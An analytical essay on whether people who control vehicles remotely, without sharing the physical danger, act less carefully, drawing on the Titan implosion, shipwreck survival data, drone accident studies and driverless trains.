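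In December 2018 Rush dived alone to 3,939 metres, deeper than the Titanic. Each acoustic sensor on the hull recorded 153 events during the dive, but OceanGate announced that it had completely validated the design. Four months later, an experienced submersible pilot who joined a dive heard noises like gunshots. He emailed Rush to warn that part of the hull might be breaking down and to ask what would make Rush stop. Rush replied that he was planning as many as five more dives. At the end of May 2019, another pilot found a crack in the hull about four feet long.

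OceanGate retired that hull and built a second one. During dives to the Titanic in 2022, its monitoring system recorded further acoustic events, and the strain readings shifted after one of them. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that these data indicated a significant structural failure, and that OceanGate had overlooked, misunderstood or deliberately ignored them.

Money and publicity gave Rush reasons to keep diving. Customers' fees went into OceanGate's ordinary bank account and paid for operations, so a cancelled expedition left the company owing people dives it might not be able to afford. Cancelling the 2019 expedition also cost it a $1.1 million sponsorship. A former director of engineering said Rush wanted to grind out the crack and dive again within three weeks, so the media would see that the company was still operating. OceanGate told customers that the delay was due to problems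 with its support ship and didn't mention the crack.

The Coast Guard blamed inadequate design and testing, including the failure to analyse how many dives the hull could withstand. It also blamed OceanGate's reliance on a monitoring system whose data the company didn't properly analyse, and a workplace where the threat of dismissal discouraged people from raising concerns. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) likewise criticized the engineering process and the analysis of the sensor data. Both investigations also found government regulation inadequate.

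Rush could have cancelled any dive, so he had more power to act on his fears than most operators do. According to a statement quoted in Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*, he "exerted full control" over the company's operations and engineering decisions.

The Coast Guard's explanation is that Rush was overconfident, was under financial pressure, and trusted the monitoring system to warn him before the hull failed. Surviving earlier dives may have made him more confident. If each dive weakens the hull a little, a successful dive reassures the pilot even though it brings failure closer. Rush may also have minded the risk less than most people would. Someone who volunteers to pilot an experimental submersible is probably less afraid of dying than the average passenger. If so, having the pilot share the risk protects passengers less than it seems to.

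### Germanwings 9525

Self-preservation cannot protect passengers from a pilot who doesn't want to live. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that he had a severe mental disorder (*D-AIPX Final Report Presentation*, 2016).

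The co-pilot still had a personal stake in keeping his licence, which may have made things worse. Pilots are supposed to report a decline in their health between medical examinations, but the BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly. He also had no specific insurance against the resulting loss of income. The threat of losing a licence is normally a safety incentive, but here it may have discouraged him from making a report that could have grounded him. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* summarizes the BEA's recommendations, which included softening the consequences of losing a licence and promoting support programmes for pilots.

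### Unequal chances in a shipwreck

Everyone on Titan died at the same instant. Ships usually sink more slowly, which gives some people a better chance of escape than others. In *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, Elinder and Erixson (2012) studied 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011 that involved more than 15,000 people. In their main sample, which left out the Titanic and the Lusitania because others had already studied them, crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers on the same ship. Seven of the 16 masters (44%) survived, a lower rate than for the crew as a whole but higher than for passengers.

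The pattern varied a lot from ship to ship. Crew had a clear advantage in nine of the 18 disasters, and in the other nine there was no clear difference. Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Every man for himself*, an earlier version of the study, reported separate figures for individual ships, including these six:

| Ship | Crew who survived | Passengers who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Norge, 1904 | 34% | 19% |
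| Titanic, 1912 | 24% | 38% |
| Empress of Ireland, 1914 | 59% | 21% |
| Lusitania, 1915 | 42% | 38% |
| Principessa Mafalda, 1927 | 87% | 70% |
| Vestris, 1928 | 70% | 41% |

The Titanic's crew did worse than its passengers, but nearly all of them were men, and only 21% of the men on board survived.

A higher survival rate among crew than passengers doesn't prove that the crew were selfish. On the Empress of Ireland, the master called all hands on deck just before a night-time collision, so the crew were awake while most passengers were asleep. Crew also know the ship and often have emergency training. There is stronger evidence of selfishness from the Principessa Mafalda. Newspapers reported that 40 of the 42 people in the first lifeboat were crew, and that they didn't go back for more passengers.

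A master on board has less incentive to avoid a wreck if he is more likely to survive it. Suppose he values his life at $10 million, like the pilot in the earlier example. If he expects a 56% chance of dying in a wreck, the rate suggested by nine deaths among 16 masters, his expected physical loss from a wreck is $5.6 million. That is still far more than a master on shore would face, but less than the $10 million he would lose if masters always went down with their ships.

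These figures come from an unusual set of wrecks. Elinder and Erixson started from an almanac's list of notable shipwrecks and kept those with at least 100 people on board, in which at least 5% survived and at least 5% died. El Faro would have been excluded for having too few people on board and too few survivors. The study also covers only what happened once a ship was in trouble, so we can't use it to determine whether masters with better chances of escape had been less careful beforehand.

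### The voyages nobody investigates

Accident reports rarely describe people who turned back from a risk, because nothing happened to them. In August 2015, a month before El Faro sank, the same master took the longer route through Old Bahama Channel to avoid Tropical Storm Erika. He told the company that it was safer, and a vice president agreed. The sister ship's master sped up to get ahead of Joaquin and came through safely. We know about these decisions only because El Faro sank and investigators went through the emails.

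Reading only accident reports can give a misleading picture of whether personal danger prevents bad decisions. Suppose 1,000 masters on board and 1,000 on shore each have to decide whether to take a ship into a hurricane, and every ship that goes in sinks. Fear for their own lives helps raise the number who stay away from 970 among those on shore to 990 among those on board. Anyone who read only the reports on the ten masters on board who ignored the warnings would conclude that personal danger was useless, when it had prevented 20 sinkings.

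El Faro and Titan therefore show that personal danger doesn't always prevent bad decisions, but we can't infer from them how often it does, or whether a master on shore would have done better. He might have had a quieter room and a larger screen, but he could also have had the same outdated forecast and the same worries about his job.

### Controllers and signallers

Air traffic controllers do not have their own lives at stake in the flights they direct. In the United States they handle more than 44,000 flights a day, and from February 2009 to January 2025 the major airlines and their regional partners had no accident that killed more than one person. Railway signallers, who decide when trains may enter each stretch of track, are in a similar position. On Britain's national rail network, no passenger died in a train collision or derailment between February 2007 and August 2020, although people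 made more than a billion journeys a year.

Pilots, drivers, engineers and better equipment deserve much of the credit for these figures. But the figures would be very hard to explain if people could be trusted with other people's lives only when their own were also at risk.

Air traffic control and railway signalling leave relatively little to individual judgment. Controllers using radar usually have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart, or three near airports, unless they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. They use standard phrases, and pilots repeat instructions back so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding. Signallers traditionally allow only one train at a time into each section of track, and a system called interlocking stops them from setting routes that conflict. Both groups have regular competence checks and can report mistakes confidentially. A required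 minimum distance leaves a controller much less room for wishful thinking than El Faro's master had when he decided how close to pass to a hurricane.

It's hard to say how much each practice contributes, because they developed together and alongside better technology, but the accidents suggest what happens when they break down. At Quintinshill in Scotland in 1915, a signalman forgot about a train standing outside his signal box, even though he had just arrived on it, and let a troop train run into it. More than 200 people died. He and his colleague had neglected to put a collar on the signal lever as a reminder that the line was occupied. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, two aircraft collided and 71 people died while a lone controller covered two workstations and his colleague rested. Neither the signalman nor the controller seems to have knowingly risked other people's lives. Forgetting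 a train and overlooking two aircraft on a collision course are failures of memory and attention, and the staffing at Überlingen was a management problem. The missing collar fits the incentive explanation better, since it is the sort of small precaution that someone might skip when his own life doesn't depend on it.

Air traffic controllers' good record is also limited evidence about aircraft without pilots, because it comes from a system in which other people do share the risk. Nearly all controllers' instructions go to someone on board who can question them and who would die if they were badly wrong. That protection isn't perfect. When an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the helicopter crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and had asked to take responsibility for avoiding it.

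A driver on a fast train usually can't stop within the distance he can see, so he has to trust that a green signal means the line is clear. His fear of death therefore does little to correct a signaller's mistake. Interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, does much more. A railway that relied on signallers' judgment instead would probably have a far worse safety record.

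## Do remote pilots fly less carefully than pilots on board?

Joslin believes that at least some remote pilots do. He writes that accident reports reveal a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among them, which has led them into unnecessary high-risk manoeuvres. His evidence is three extracts from transcripts of US military drone accidents. In one, a crew member says, "Dude, uh, we're not sure what the aircraft is doing," and then, "Yeah, we crashed." In another, someone calls the aircraft a pig because it is climbing badly, and soon afterwards says it is falling out of the sky.

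The crews do sound relaxed, but three extracts don't show how common that is. Joslin doesn't say how many transcripts he read or how he picked these. All three flights ended in a crash, so we don't know whether crews who landed safely talked the same way. He also offers no recordings of pilots on board for comparison. People who share the danger can sound relaxed too. About two hours before his ship lost propulsion, El Faro's master said he had slept "like a baby".

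The words could also come from a crew that doesn't know what its aircraft is doing and is trying hard to find out. A better test would take random recordings of remote and on-board crews, including uneventful flights, and have raters score how each crew handled risk without knowing which crews were remote. Even then, the crews' decisions would be better evidence of their care than their tone.

### Staying for another half-hour

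*Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) describes one such decision. On 29 March 2013, a crew in Fargo, North Dakota, was flying a Predator, an armed surveillance drone, near Kandahar in Afghanistan. A weather technician warned of an approaching front and recommended leaving at 10:00. At 9:45, a base that expected an imminent attack asked for support, and the crew and technician agreed to stay for up to 30 minutes longer. Lightning struck the ground within 10 nautical miles at 9:56. The crew began to leave at 10:28. The aircraft flew into cloud at 10:35, and the crew lost contact with it four minutes later. Air Force investigators concluded that lightning had damaged its electrical circuits.

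Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew might have stayed because a crash couldn't hurt them. The investigators found no evidence that human factors had contributed, and pilots on board might also have stayed to protect the soldiers below.

The crew may have been right to stay. Suppose the delay added 5 percentage points to the chance of a crash. Air & Space Forces Magazine valued another Predator, which crashed in Iraq, at $4.5 million, so the expected loss would be $225,000. With two people on board, each valuing their life at $10 million, the expected loss would be $1,225,000. The same delay could be sensible with an empty aircraft but reckless with people on board, so remote crews who take more risks may be judging them correctly. It would be more worrying if they took more risks than onboard pilots when the same number of people could die, but military drones carry nobody, so they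 provide little evidence about that.

### What motion tells a pilot

Joslin refers to "numerous studies" to support his claim that a sense of motion makes remote pilots less aggressive, but he doesn't name any. An early source for the idea is *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing* (Hing and Oh, 2008), which proposed putting remote pilots on a moving platform. The paper described a test bed for studying pilots and left tests on people for later.

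In *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*, Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues then ran what they believed was the first systematic test. They recruited 16 people, four of whom couldn't do the task. The other 12 sat in a cabin on the end of a robot arm and flew a small four-rotor drone using its onboard camera. They had to move it about three and a half metres across a hall and hold it almost still for three seconds. Each person made 27 attempts with the real drone and 27 with a simulated one, under three conditions. The cabin either tilted three times as much as the drone, produced an artificial pull towards the target, or stayed still.

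| Cabin motion | Stick movement, real drone | Time, real drone | Stick movement, simulated drone | Time, simulated drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilts with the drone | 0.131 | 68 s | 0.085 | 60 s |
| Pulls towards the target | 0.147 | 72 s | 0.109 | 67 s |
| None | 0.151 | 67 s | 0.110 | 45 s |

Stick movement, measured as the control stick's average distance from its centre, was 13% smaller with tilting than with no motion for the real drone, and 22% smaller for the simulated one. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues thought that people who felt the drone move were more careful about strong or erratic commands, as if they were on board. They called this "shared fate", a term they credited to Hing and Oh, but attributed the extra care to better awareness of what the drone was doing.

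The experiment didn't measure willingness to take risks. Nobody was in danger in any condition, and software overrode the controls if the drone got too close to a wall. Some of the gentleness with the simulated drone may reflect slower flying, because covering the same distance in less time requires pushing the stick further. Speed can't explain the result with the real drone, where the times were similar.

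The artificial pull helps show whether motion made people gentler by giving them information or by giving them a sense of danger. If being moved around were enough to make people cautious, the pull should have made them gentler too, but their stick movements were about the same as with no motion. Only the motion that let them feel how the drone was tilting made a clear difference. This isn't conclusive, since participants said they had ignored the pull and relied on the screen.

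In *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs*, a later experiment, Venrooij, Lächele and colleagues (2014) asked people to hold a simulated aircraft steady in gusts from the side. With motion, people performed better and moved the stick more. If motion made pilots gentler by giving them a sense of danger, they would have moved it less. The information that motion provides explains both experiments, because someone who can feel the aircraft drift corrects a gust sooner and, in still air, can avoid overcorrecting.

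Motion could still frighten pilots as well as inform them, and perhaps Joslin hopes it will. Besides the noises, vibration and smells he recommends for control stations, he suggests virtual-reality headsets, wind and sudden changes of temperature. He also wants regulators to consider shared fate when they set rules for training and licensing remote pilots. But pilots would know they were safe, and realistic smoke might distract them in an emergency. Hobbs recommends the more modest approach of finding out which cues help, then showing that they justify the cost and complexity.

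### An engine failure nobody hears

The FAA has tested one of these cues, sound. Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, had 32 people fly a simulated drone for about 40 minutes, during which the engine and the heading control each failed. Half were qualified pilots and half had never flown. When something failed, a number on the display turned red. Half the participants also heard engine noise throughout and an alarm at each failure.

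A quarter of the participants failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds without sound, but everyone responded in time with it. Sound didn't improve responses to heading failures, so more cues don't always help. Participants heard the alarm and the engine noise together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

The participants who responded slowly were personally no safer than those who responded in time, but they differed in what they could hear. An investigator looking only at the slow responses might have mistaken this for carelessness. Williams cites earlier research in which 26.5% of the Predator accidents reviewed involved problems with instruments and sensory feedback. Flying experience made no significant difference to how people responded to the engine failure, so being used to flying with their own lives at stake didn't noticeably help the pilots.

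### Twenty-one decisions

Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) studied judgment in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*. They showed a 33-minute recording of a simulated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool to 60 people: 15 professional pilots, 15 private pilots, 15 video game players and 15 people with no experience of flying or video games. The recording paused at 21 problems, and participants had 45 seconds each time to choose one of three options, which always included leaving the automation in control and taking over manually. Seven problems were low in danger, seven medium and seven high, and two experts had agreed on the best answer to each.

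On average, participants chose the best answer to 5.1 of the seven low-danger problems, 5.3 of the medium-danger ones and 4.3 of the high-danger ones. The average correlation between their confidence and whether they were right fell from 0.40 at low danger to 0.07 at high danger. Professional pilots got 15.7 of the 21 answers right and people with no experience got 13.5, but the differences between the four groups weren't statistically significant.

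We can learn little from this about shared fate. All the participants supervised from the ground, so there was no on-board group to compare them with, and they knew their answers had little real consequence. Wheatcroft and colleagues also used danger to make the decisions harder, so the lower scores may reflect that difficulty. A wrong answer isn't necessarily reckless, because someone can take over manually out of excessive caution.

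### Comparing drones and jets at the same age

The accident record of drones used to look much worse than that of crewed aircraft. According to Hobbs, some types of drone in the early 2000s had accident rates 30 to 300 times that of general aviation, which is mostly private and small commercial flying. In 2015, accidents destroyed 4.0 of the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drones per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 of its crewed aircraft. Hobbs considers counts of destroyed aircraft more reliable for comparison than counts of all accidents, because services are less likely to omit destroyed aircraft or define them differently.

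More recent figures don't show whether the tenfold gap has closed, because they count accidents without giving flying hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* reports that the Air Force's public accident data for the MQ-9 stop at fiscal 2021. From 2015 to 2021, the service averaged nearly 4.6 MQ-9s lost and 7.2 Class A mishaps a year. Class A is the most serious category and covers deaths, permanent total disability, destroyed aircraft and very expensive damage. The Air Force recorded three Class A mishaps with uncrewed aircraft in 2025 up to 5 August.

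The tenfold gap also partly reflects the age of the fleets. Aircraft types tend to have more accidents when they are new, as crews and engineers discover their faults. Jaussi and Hoffmann therefore compared the MQ-9 with crewed military aircraft at the point when each type had flown the same number of hours. These are the cumulative numbers of Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours:

| Hours flown by the whole fleet | MQ-9 | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 |
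|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| 337,500 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The MQ-9's record was significantly better than the F-16's. It didn't differ significantly from those of the other two aircraft, or from those of the U-2, B-1 and F-22 over fewer hours.

This comparison makes the drone look somewhat safer than it should. The F-16, F-15 and A-10 all reached a million hours in the mid-1980s, when Air Force flying was generally more dangerous. The F-22 is a fairer comparison because it reached 100,000 hours only a year after the MQ-9, and its rate at 225,000 hours was slightly lower (5.8 against 6.4). The definition of a Class A mishap also depends partly on repair costs, so damage to an expensive jet is more likely to qualify than damage to a drone. Jaussi and Hoffmann applied their statistical test to cumulative rates, each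 of which includes all the earlier accidents, so their finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that the aircraft were equally safe.

The MQ-9's own record is more informative, because its cumulative accident rate fell by about 70% while its pilots remained on the ground. If their lack of personal danger added the same amount to the accident rate throughout, it can't have caused most of the early accidents, though it could still account for some of those that remain.

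If remote pilots knowingly accept more risk, bad decisions should make up a larger share of their errors than of errors by pilots on board. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite three studies of Predator and Reaper accidents in which skill errors were the most common, followed by decision errors and then perception errors. The order is the same for crewed aircraft. But *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a research review, describes an analysis by Grindley and colleagues of 77 drone accident reports in which decision errors were the most common. It also describes a study of US military drones in which rule violations were much more common in the Army than in the Air Force or Navy. None of these pilots was on board, so something else must explain the difference between the services, perhaps training or supervision.

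Jaussi and Hoffmann cite another study, in which human error contributed to 42% of 52 serious Predator and Reaper accidents between 2004 and 2012. Pilots played a part in 75% of non-commercial general aviation accidents in the United States in 2014. Frequent breakdowns would lower the percentage for drones even if their pilots made just as many mistakes, so these figures don't show that remote pilots make fewer.

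### Other reasons why drones crash

Uncertified and unreliable parts are an alternative explanation. The Air Force bought the Predator as a technology demonstration and rushed it into combat before certification requirements had matured. Parts can still fail on established types, as when an MQ-9's propeller fell off over the Mediterranean. Investigators found that a ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure" was involved. Personal danger could matter indirectly, since pilots on board an aircraft with that ring might have complained more loudly about it.

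When an aircraft has little redundancy, one fault can destroy it. Task & Purpose reported on an MQ-9 whose fuel system shut down, apparently because a wire had rubbed against something and shorted. The ground equipment needs backups too. In his presentation *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs quotes a remote pilot who told him about losing contact with every aircraft after the power company cut a line. The station's emergency power ran out after 18 minutes, before the generators started.

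Poor control stations cause mistakes that a conventional cockpit would make less likely. The pilot of NASA's Ikhana drone had to go through seven steps with a trackball and menus to answer a routine air traffic control request to identify the aircraft on radar, which takes one step in a conventional aircraft. Another operator put a manual down on a keyboard and accidentally started the countdown to destroy the aircraft, but noticed in time. The 2026 review describes an analysis of 88 accidents involving two types of drone flown from the same control station. The human errors didn't differ between the two types, and the analyst suspected the station was the cause.

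Signal delay makes precise control difficult. Hobbs notes that even delays under a tenth of a second can affect how well people follow a moving target. The link can also fail completely, so drones carry a plan to follow if they lose contact, and the pilot may need to update it as often as every ten minutes. One crew forgot, leaving a plan that would have flown the aircraft into terrain, but the next crew spotted the error at handover. Another pilot got tired of a drone wasting fuel by turning for home whenever the link dropped, and set it to wait almost the length of the mission before turning back. Someone might neglect the tedious task of updating a plan that the aircraft will probably never use when only other people are in danger. But the task is also easy to forget, and a pilot on board doesn't have to do it.

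Boredom is harder to fix than a badly placed switch. Hobbs warns that a comfortable, quiet room can make tired people sleepier, and that banning visitors or removing windows to prevent distraction may make the work even duller. He suggests letting pilots stand, or using devices like those in locomotives that check whether the driver is alert. Williams expected more automation to make participants complacent and found no sign of it, but a 40-minute flight with four failures is very different from a long, dull shift.

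Several problems can occur in one accident. In June 2016, an MQ-9 began to climb unexpectedly shortly after a new crew took control, because the crew had unknowingly switched on a minimum altitude setting. The pilot took manual control with a command that also disabled the automatic stall protection, then returned to the handover checklist. He missed the visual and audible stall warnings, and the aircraft spiralled into the ground. A pilot on board might have felt the stall coming. Investigators blamed the pilot for putting the checklist first and for not following the stall recovery procedure. Neither error suggests that he was willing to take risks.

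The last explanation is that owners are more willing to lose an aircraft with nobody in it. They may buy fewer backups, inspect parts less often or fly in worse weather. The MQ-9 with the faulty wire was on a 19-hour mission, its first since mechanics changed the engine, and crews hadn't made a short test flight beforehand. Its owner might have insisted on one if a pilot had been on board. This willingness has limits, because the last MQ-9s the Air Force bought cost $16 million each. A general told Congress in May 2026 that the service was "concerned about how they've attrited", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*, although he was speaking after losses in the Iran war.

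An owner's willingness to lose an aircraft, unlike bad switches and slow signals, results from having no one on board. That willingness could make drones less safe even if every remote pilot were as careful as a pilot on board. It might not extend to owners of air taxis, because their aircraft would carry passengers.

### When there is nobody on board to save

When an engine fails, a pilot on board looks first for an airport and then for somewhere else to land. If everyone walks away, the landing is a success even if it wrecks the aircraft. With nobody on board, saving the drone matters only if it doesn't endanger other people. Hobbs lists the remote pilot's options: try for a runway, land or ditch elsewhere, release a parachute, or deliberately crash somewhere likely to be empty.

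Suppose a damaged drone worth $5 million could try to reach a runway by flying over a town, with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 2% chance of killing someone. Ditching it in a lake would destroy it but endanger nobody. If we value a life at $10 million, flying over the town has an expected cost of $700,000, with $500,000 for the drone and $200,000 for the possible death. Ditching costs $5 million, so by this calculation the pilot should try for the runway. If the chance of killing someone were 50%, the expected cost of the flight would rise to $5.5 million, and the pilot should choose the lake. Many people would choose the lake at a lower risk of death than this calculation requires, because the townspeople never agreed to the risk.

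A deliberate crash takes skill and preparation. The pilot may need to check the chosen site through a camera and send the commands early, because the link can drop as the aircraft descends. Someone can also send the termination command by mistake, which is how the Air Force first lost a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. Hobbs and a colleague recommend requiring crews to take two different actions before the aircraft will obey such a command.

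The number of destroyed drones is a poor measure of how careful their pilots are, because the total includes deliberate losses as well as crashes caused by inattention. A pilot may ditch a damaged drone in a lake to protect a town, for example. Sometimes software brings the drone down without a human decision. When an electrical fault cut off all communication with a Predator in Iraq, its software shut down the engine and put it into a spin.

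When a remotely piloted aircraft carries passengers, crashing it deliberately is no longer the safe choice, and the remote pilot must protect the same passengers as a pilot on board would. Flying empty drones may be poor preparation for this. A pilot who has spent years treating the aircraft as expendable would need different training before flying an air taxi.

### A question still open

Hobbs ended his 2016 chapter by asking whether the lack of shared fate affects remote pilots' decisions. The 2026 review doesn't answer that question. It mentions shared fate only once, when it attributes to Wheatcroft and colleagues a statement that remote pilots may manoeuvre more aggressively because they don't suffer the consequences. The words it quotes don't appear in their paper, and their experiment couldn't have tested the claim. The review describes no study that isolates the effect of personal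 risk, and every participant in the experiments on motion, sound and judgment was equally safe.

Researchers could test whether pilots fly less carefully from the ground by using an aircraft like the Cessna Caravan. They would build two identical windowless control stations with the same signal delay, one in the cabin and one on a ground platform that reproduced the aircraft's motion and noise. Pilots would work in pairs. On some flights the pilot in control would sit in the cabin while the partner stayed on the ground, and on others they would swap places, so that the number of people on board never changed. Every flight would also carry a safety pilot. On a third set of flights, the pilot in control would fly from the ground with the platform's motion and noise switched off.

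Comparing the two kinds of ground flight would show what the cues contribute, and comparing the cabin with the moving ground station would show what the pilot's own exposure adds. The pilots would have to give something up to be careful, which people usually didn't have to do in the experiments on deciding for others. An optional check might take ten minutes of their free time, or a wide detour around cloud might get them home late. Researchers would record how often pilots did the checks, how much room they left around bad weather and when they turned back.

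If each pilot flew only once, the experiment would need about 390 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the cabin and the moving ground station. It would need fewer if each pilot flew from both places. Pilots on the ground might also feel more distant from the people on board, even if the motion were realistic, so a difference wouldn't prove that fear for their own lives was the cause.

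A laboratory version could control for distance. Every pilot would use the same simulator, and a crash would give a harmless but unpleasant electric shock to a volunteer in the next room. Half of the pilots, chosen at random, would also get the shock. Both groups would be equally far from the volunteer and see the same displays, so any difference in care would come from the pilots' own exposure. However, the way pilots respond to the risk of a brief shock may not show how they would respond to the risk of a fatal crash.

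## What happened on railways when the driver left the cab?

Railways have run trains without a driver in the cab for decades, often with passengers on board, whereas military drones never carry passengers. A train can only follow its track, and automatic equipment can often stop it before it hits anything. These constraints limit the harm a careless operator can do, but they also make accident rates a poorer guide to whether operators have become less careful.

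Drivers have left the cab in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Where the operator is | Who a crash could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Yard locomotive controlled by radio | On the ground, near the wagons | The operator and other yard workers |
| Driverless metro | In a control room | Passengers and anyone on the track |
| Driverless ore train | In a control room | Track workers, crews of other trains, people at crossings |
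| Main-line train driven by video | At a desk, perhaps in another city | Everyone on board and anyone on the track |

Only the yard worker still shares the physical danger.

### Controlling a locomotive from the ground

Crews in American freight yards sort wagons into trains by pushing and pulling them between tracks. Traditionally, an engineer drove the locomotive while two workers on the ground set the switches, coupled the wagons and signalled to the engineer. Around 2002, large railroads began replacing the engineer with an onboard computer, which one of the ground workers controls with a transmitter worn at the waist.

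A Senate committee asked whether this was safe, and the answer came in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety of Remote Control Locomotive (RCL) Operations* (2006). The agency counted accidents and injuries on yard and industrial tracks at 38 railroads from December 2003 to December 2004. These are the rates per million miles of yard switching:

| | Remote control | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
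| Accidents, all railroads | 22.42 | 17.89 |
| Accidents, three railroads that used both methods widely | 24.09 | 24.52 |
| Accidents caused by human factors, all railroads | 13.51 | 9.41 |
| Employee injuries, all railroads | 6.49 | 8.14 |
| Employee injuries, the same three railroads | 6.58 | 9.54 |

Across the industry, remote-control crews had 25% more accidents per mile than conventional crews. The agency attributed this largely to differences between the railroads using each method, because the railroad with the best historical record on human error used conventional crews almost exclusively. At the three railroads that used both methods widely, the two methods had nearly identical accident rates. The gap in human-factor accidents could have the same explanation.

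These figures can't rule out a modest difference. There were only 473 remote-control accidents, and chance could easily move a count of that size by 9% in either direction. The agency also relied on each railroad to divide its own mileage between the two methods. At one point the report attributes about 85% of all yard-switching miles to the three railroads, which can't be right because at their accident rates they would have had more accidents than all 38 railroads reported. An interim report on seven months of 2003 had put the remote-control accident rate 13.5% below the conventional rate, before the agency gathered more data and changed its method.

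The lower injury rate is less encouraging than it looks, because a remote-control crew has two people who could be hurt instead of three. At the three railroads, injuries per mile were 31% lower, about what we would expect with a third fewer workers. Across the industry they were only 20% lower, which suggests a higher risk for each remaining worker. Injuries per hour worked would have been a better measure, but the agency didn't have the data. BLET, a union for locomotive engineers and other train crew, had already called the mileage figures behind the preliminary rates "very problematic".

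Remote operators in a yard have an obvious reason to be careful, since the locomotive they control can hit them. On 7 December 2003, a foreman in San Antonio, Texas, started his locomotive moving by remote control and walked towards a switch he needed to set. The locomotive struck him from behind and killed him. He was working alone, according to BLET, and the NTSB considered the railroad's improper installation of power-assisted switches a major cause. During the 13 months of the study, two people died in remote-control work and two in comparable conventional work.

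Researchers who examined six remote-control accidents in detail found that operators had lost track of the situation in five of them, and that controlling the wagons from a distance had contributed in four of those five. They identified seven skill errors, mostly lapses of attention, and four decision errors. In focus groups, operators said they could lose track of which way the locomotive was moving when they were away from it.

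The Federal Railroad Administration's *A Comparative Risk Assessment of Remote Control Locomotive Operations* (2006) relied on judgment because accident data didn't yet exist. Researchers compared remote control with conventional switching by scoring the likelihood and severity of the worst credible version of 19 things that could go wrong with each. Remote control scored 197 in total and conventional switching 143. Experts who estimated the chance of human error also tended to rate remote control as riskier. A second way of estimating error showed no overall difference, and the researchers called their results preliminary.

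The yard figures are an odd test of shared fate, because leaving the cab may have put the operator in more danger. The Federal Railroad Administration regarded the cab as protection, and argued for that reason that anyone controlling a train on the main line should be inside it. If personal danger greatly improved safety, we might expect remote-control crews to have had fewer accidents, and they didn't. But they had also lost the engineer's view from the front and taken on the engineer's work, which could have cancelled out any benefit.

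### Metros with nobody at the front

*Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (Michel, Richard and Berdal, 2024) describes Lille's metro as the first automatic subway in the world and mentions lines 1 and 14 in Paris as other examples. Control room staff supervise the trains and, like signallers, are in no danger from a collision that might injure hundreds of passengers.

Even a much lower accident rate on driverless metros would be weak evidence about the effect of removing the driver, because these lines often have other features that would prevent accidents with a driver on board too. Many have doors along the platform edge, which stop people from falling or jumping onto the track. Fences, tunnels and viaducts usually keep out road traffic and pedestrians. The signalling also tends to be newer, and automatically controls each train's speed and its distance from the train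 ahead.

Line 1 in Paris ran with drivers for more than a century before becoming fully driverless in 2012. Comparing its safety before and after the conversion would not isolate the effect of removing drivers, because the operator also installed platform doors and new signalling. The right comparison would be with a line that got the same equipment and kept its drivers.

Removing the driver takes away someone who can notice faults as well as fear a crash. In June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama, Japan, set off backwards from the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. A driver would probably have felt the train going the wrong way and braked, even without fearing for their own life.

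Other railways can't simply copy the metros, because main-line and freight trains are more likely than metros to meet unexpected events (Pacaux-Lemoine, Gadmer and Richard, 2020, *Train remote driving*).

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless trains across the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia since 2019. The trains carry iron ore, and the trade magazine Mining & Quarry World reported that there were about 50 of them. Because nobody is on board, a crash mainly threatens the company's property, though it could also kill a track worker or the crew of another train.

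In May 2024, a collision about 80 kilometres from Karratha damaged three locomotives and derailed 22 wagons, but injured nobody. Early accounts disagreed about which train hit the other. Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reported that a driverless train had run into the back of a stationary one. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) initially said a recovery train had reportedly hit the driverless train it was going to retrieve.

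Rio Tinto suspended a procedure called "on-site override" while the investigation into the collision continued, according to Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*. A union claimed the override command had gone to the wrong train, while the company said its signalling, software and operating procedures were safe. If the union is right, the collision was caused by a mix-up that was possible only because the automation could be overridden. Someone sitting in one of the trains might have checked the command more carefully, but people also mix up numbers when their own lives are at risk.

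The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, didn't take up this collision. It also declined to investigate the September 2022 derailment of a loaded driverless train, as Australian Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident* reported, and left both cases to the regulator. Other driverless trains derailed in June 2023 and February 2024. Mining & Quarry World wrote that none of the derailments it covered injured anyone or was linked to automation. This is some reassurance, but a magazine article can't replace an investigator's report on what failed and why.

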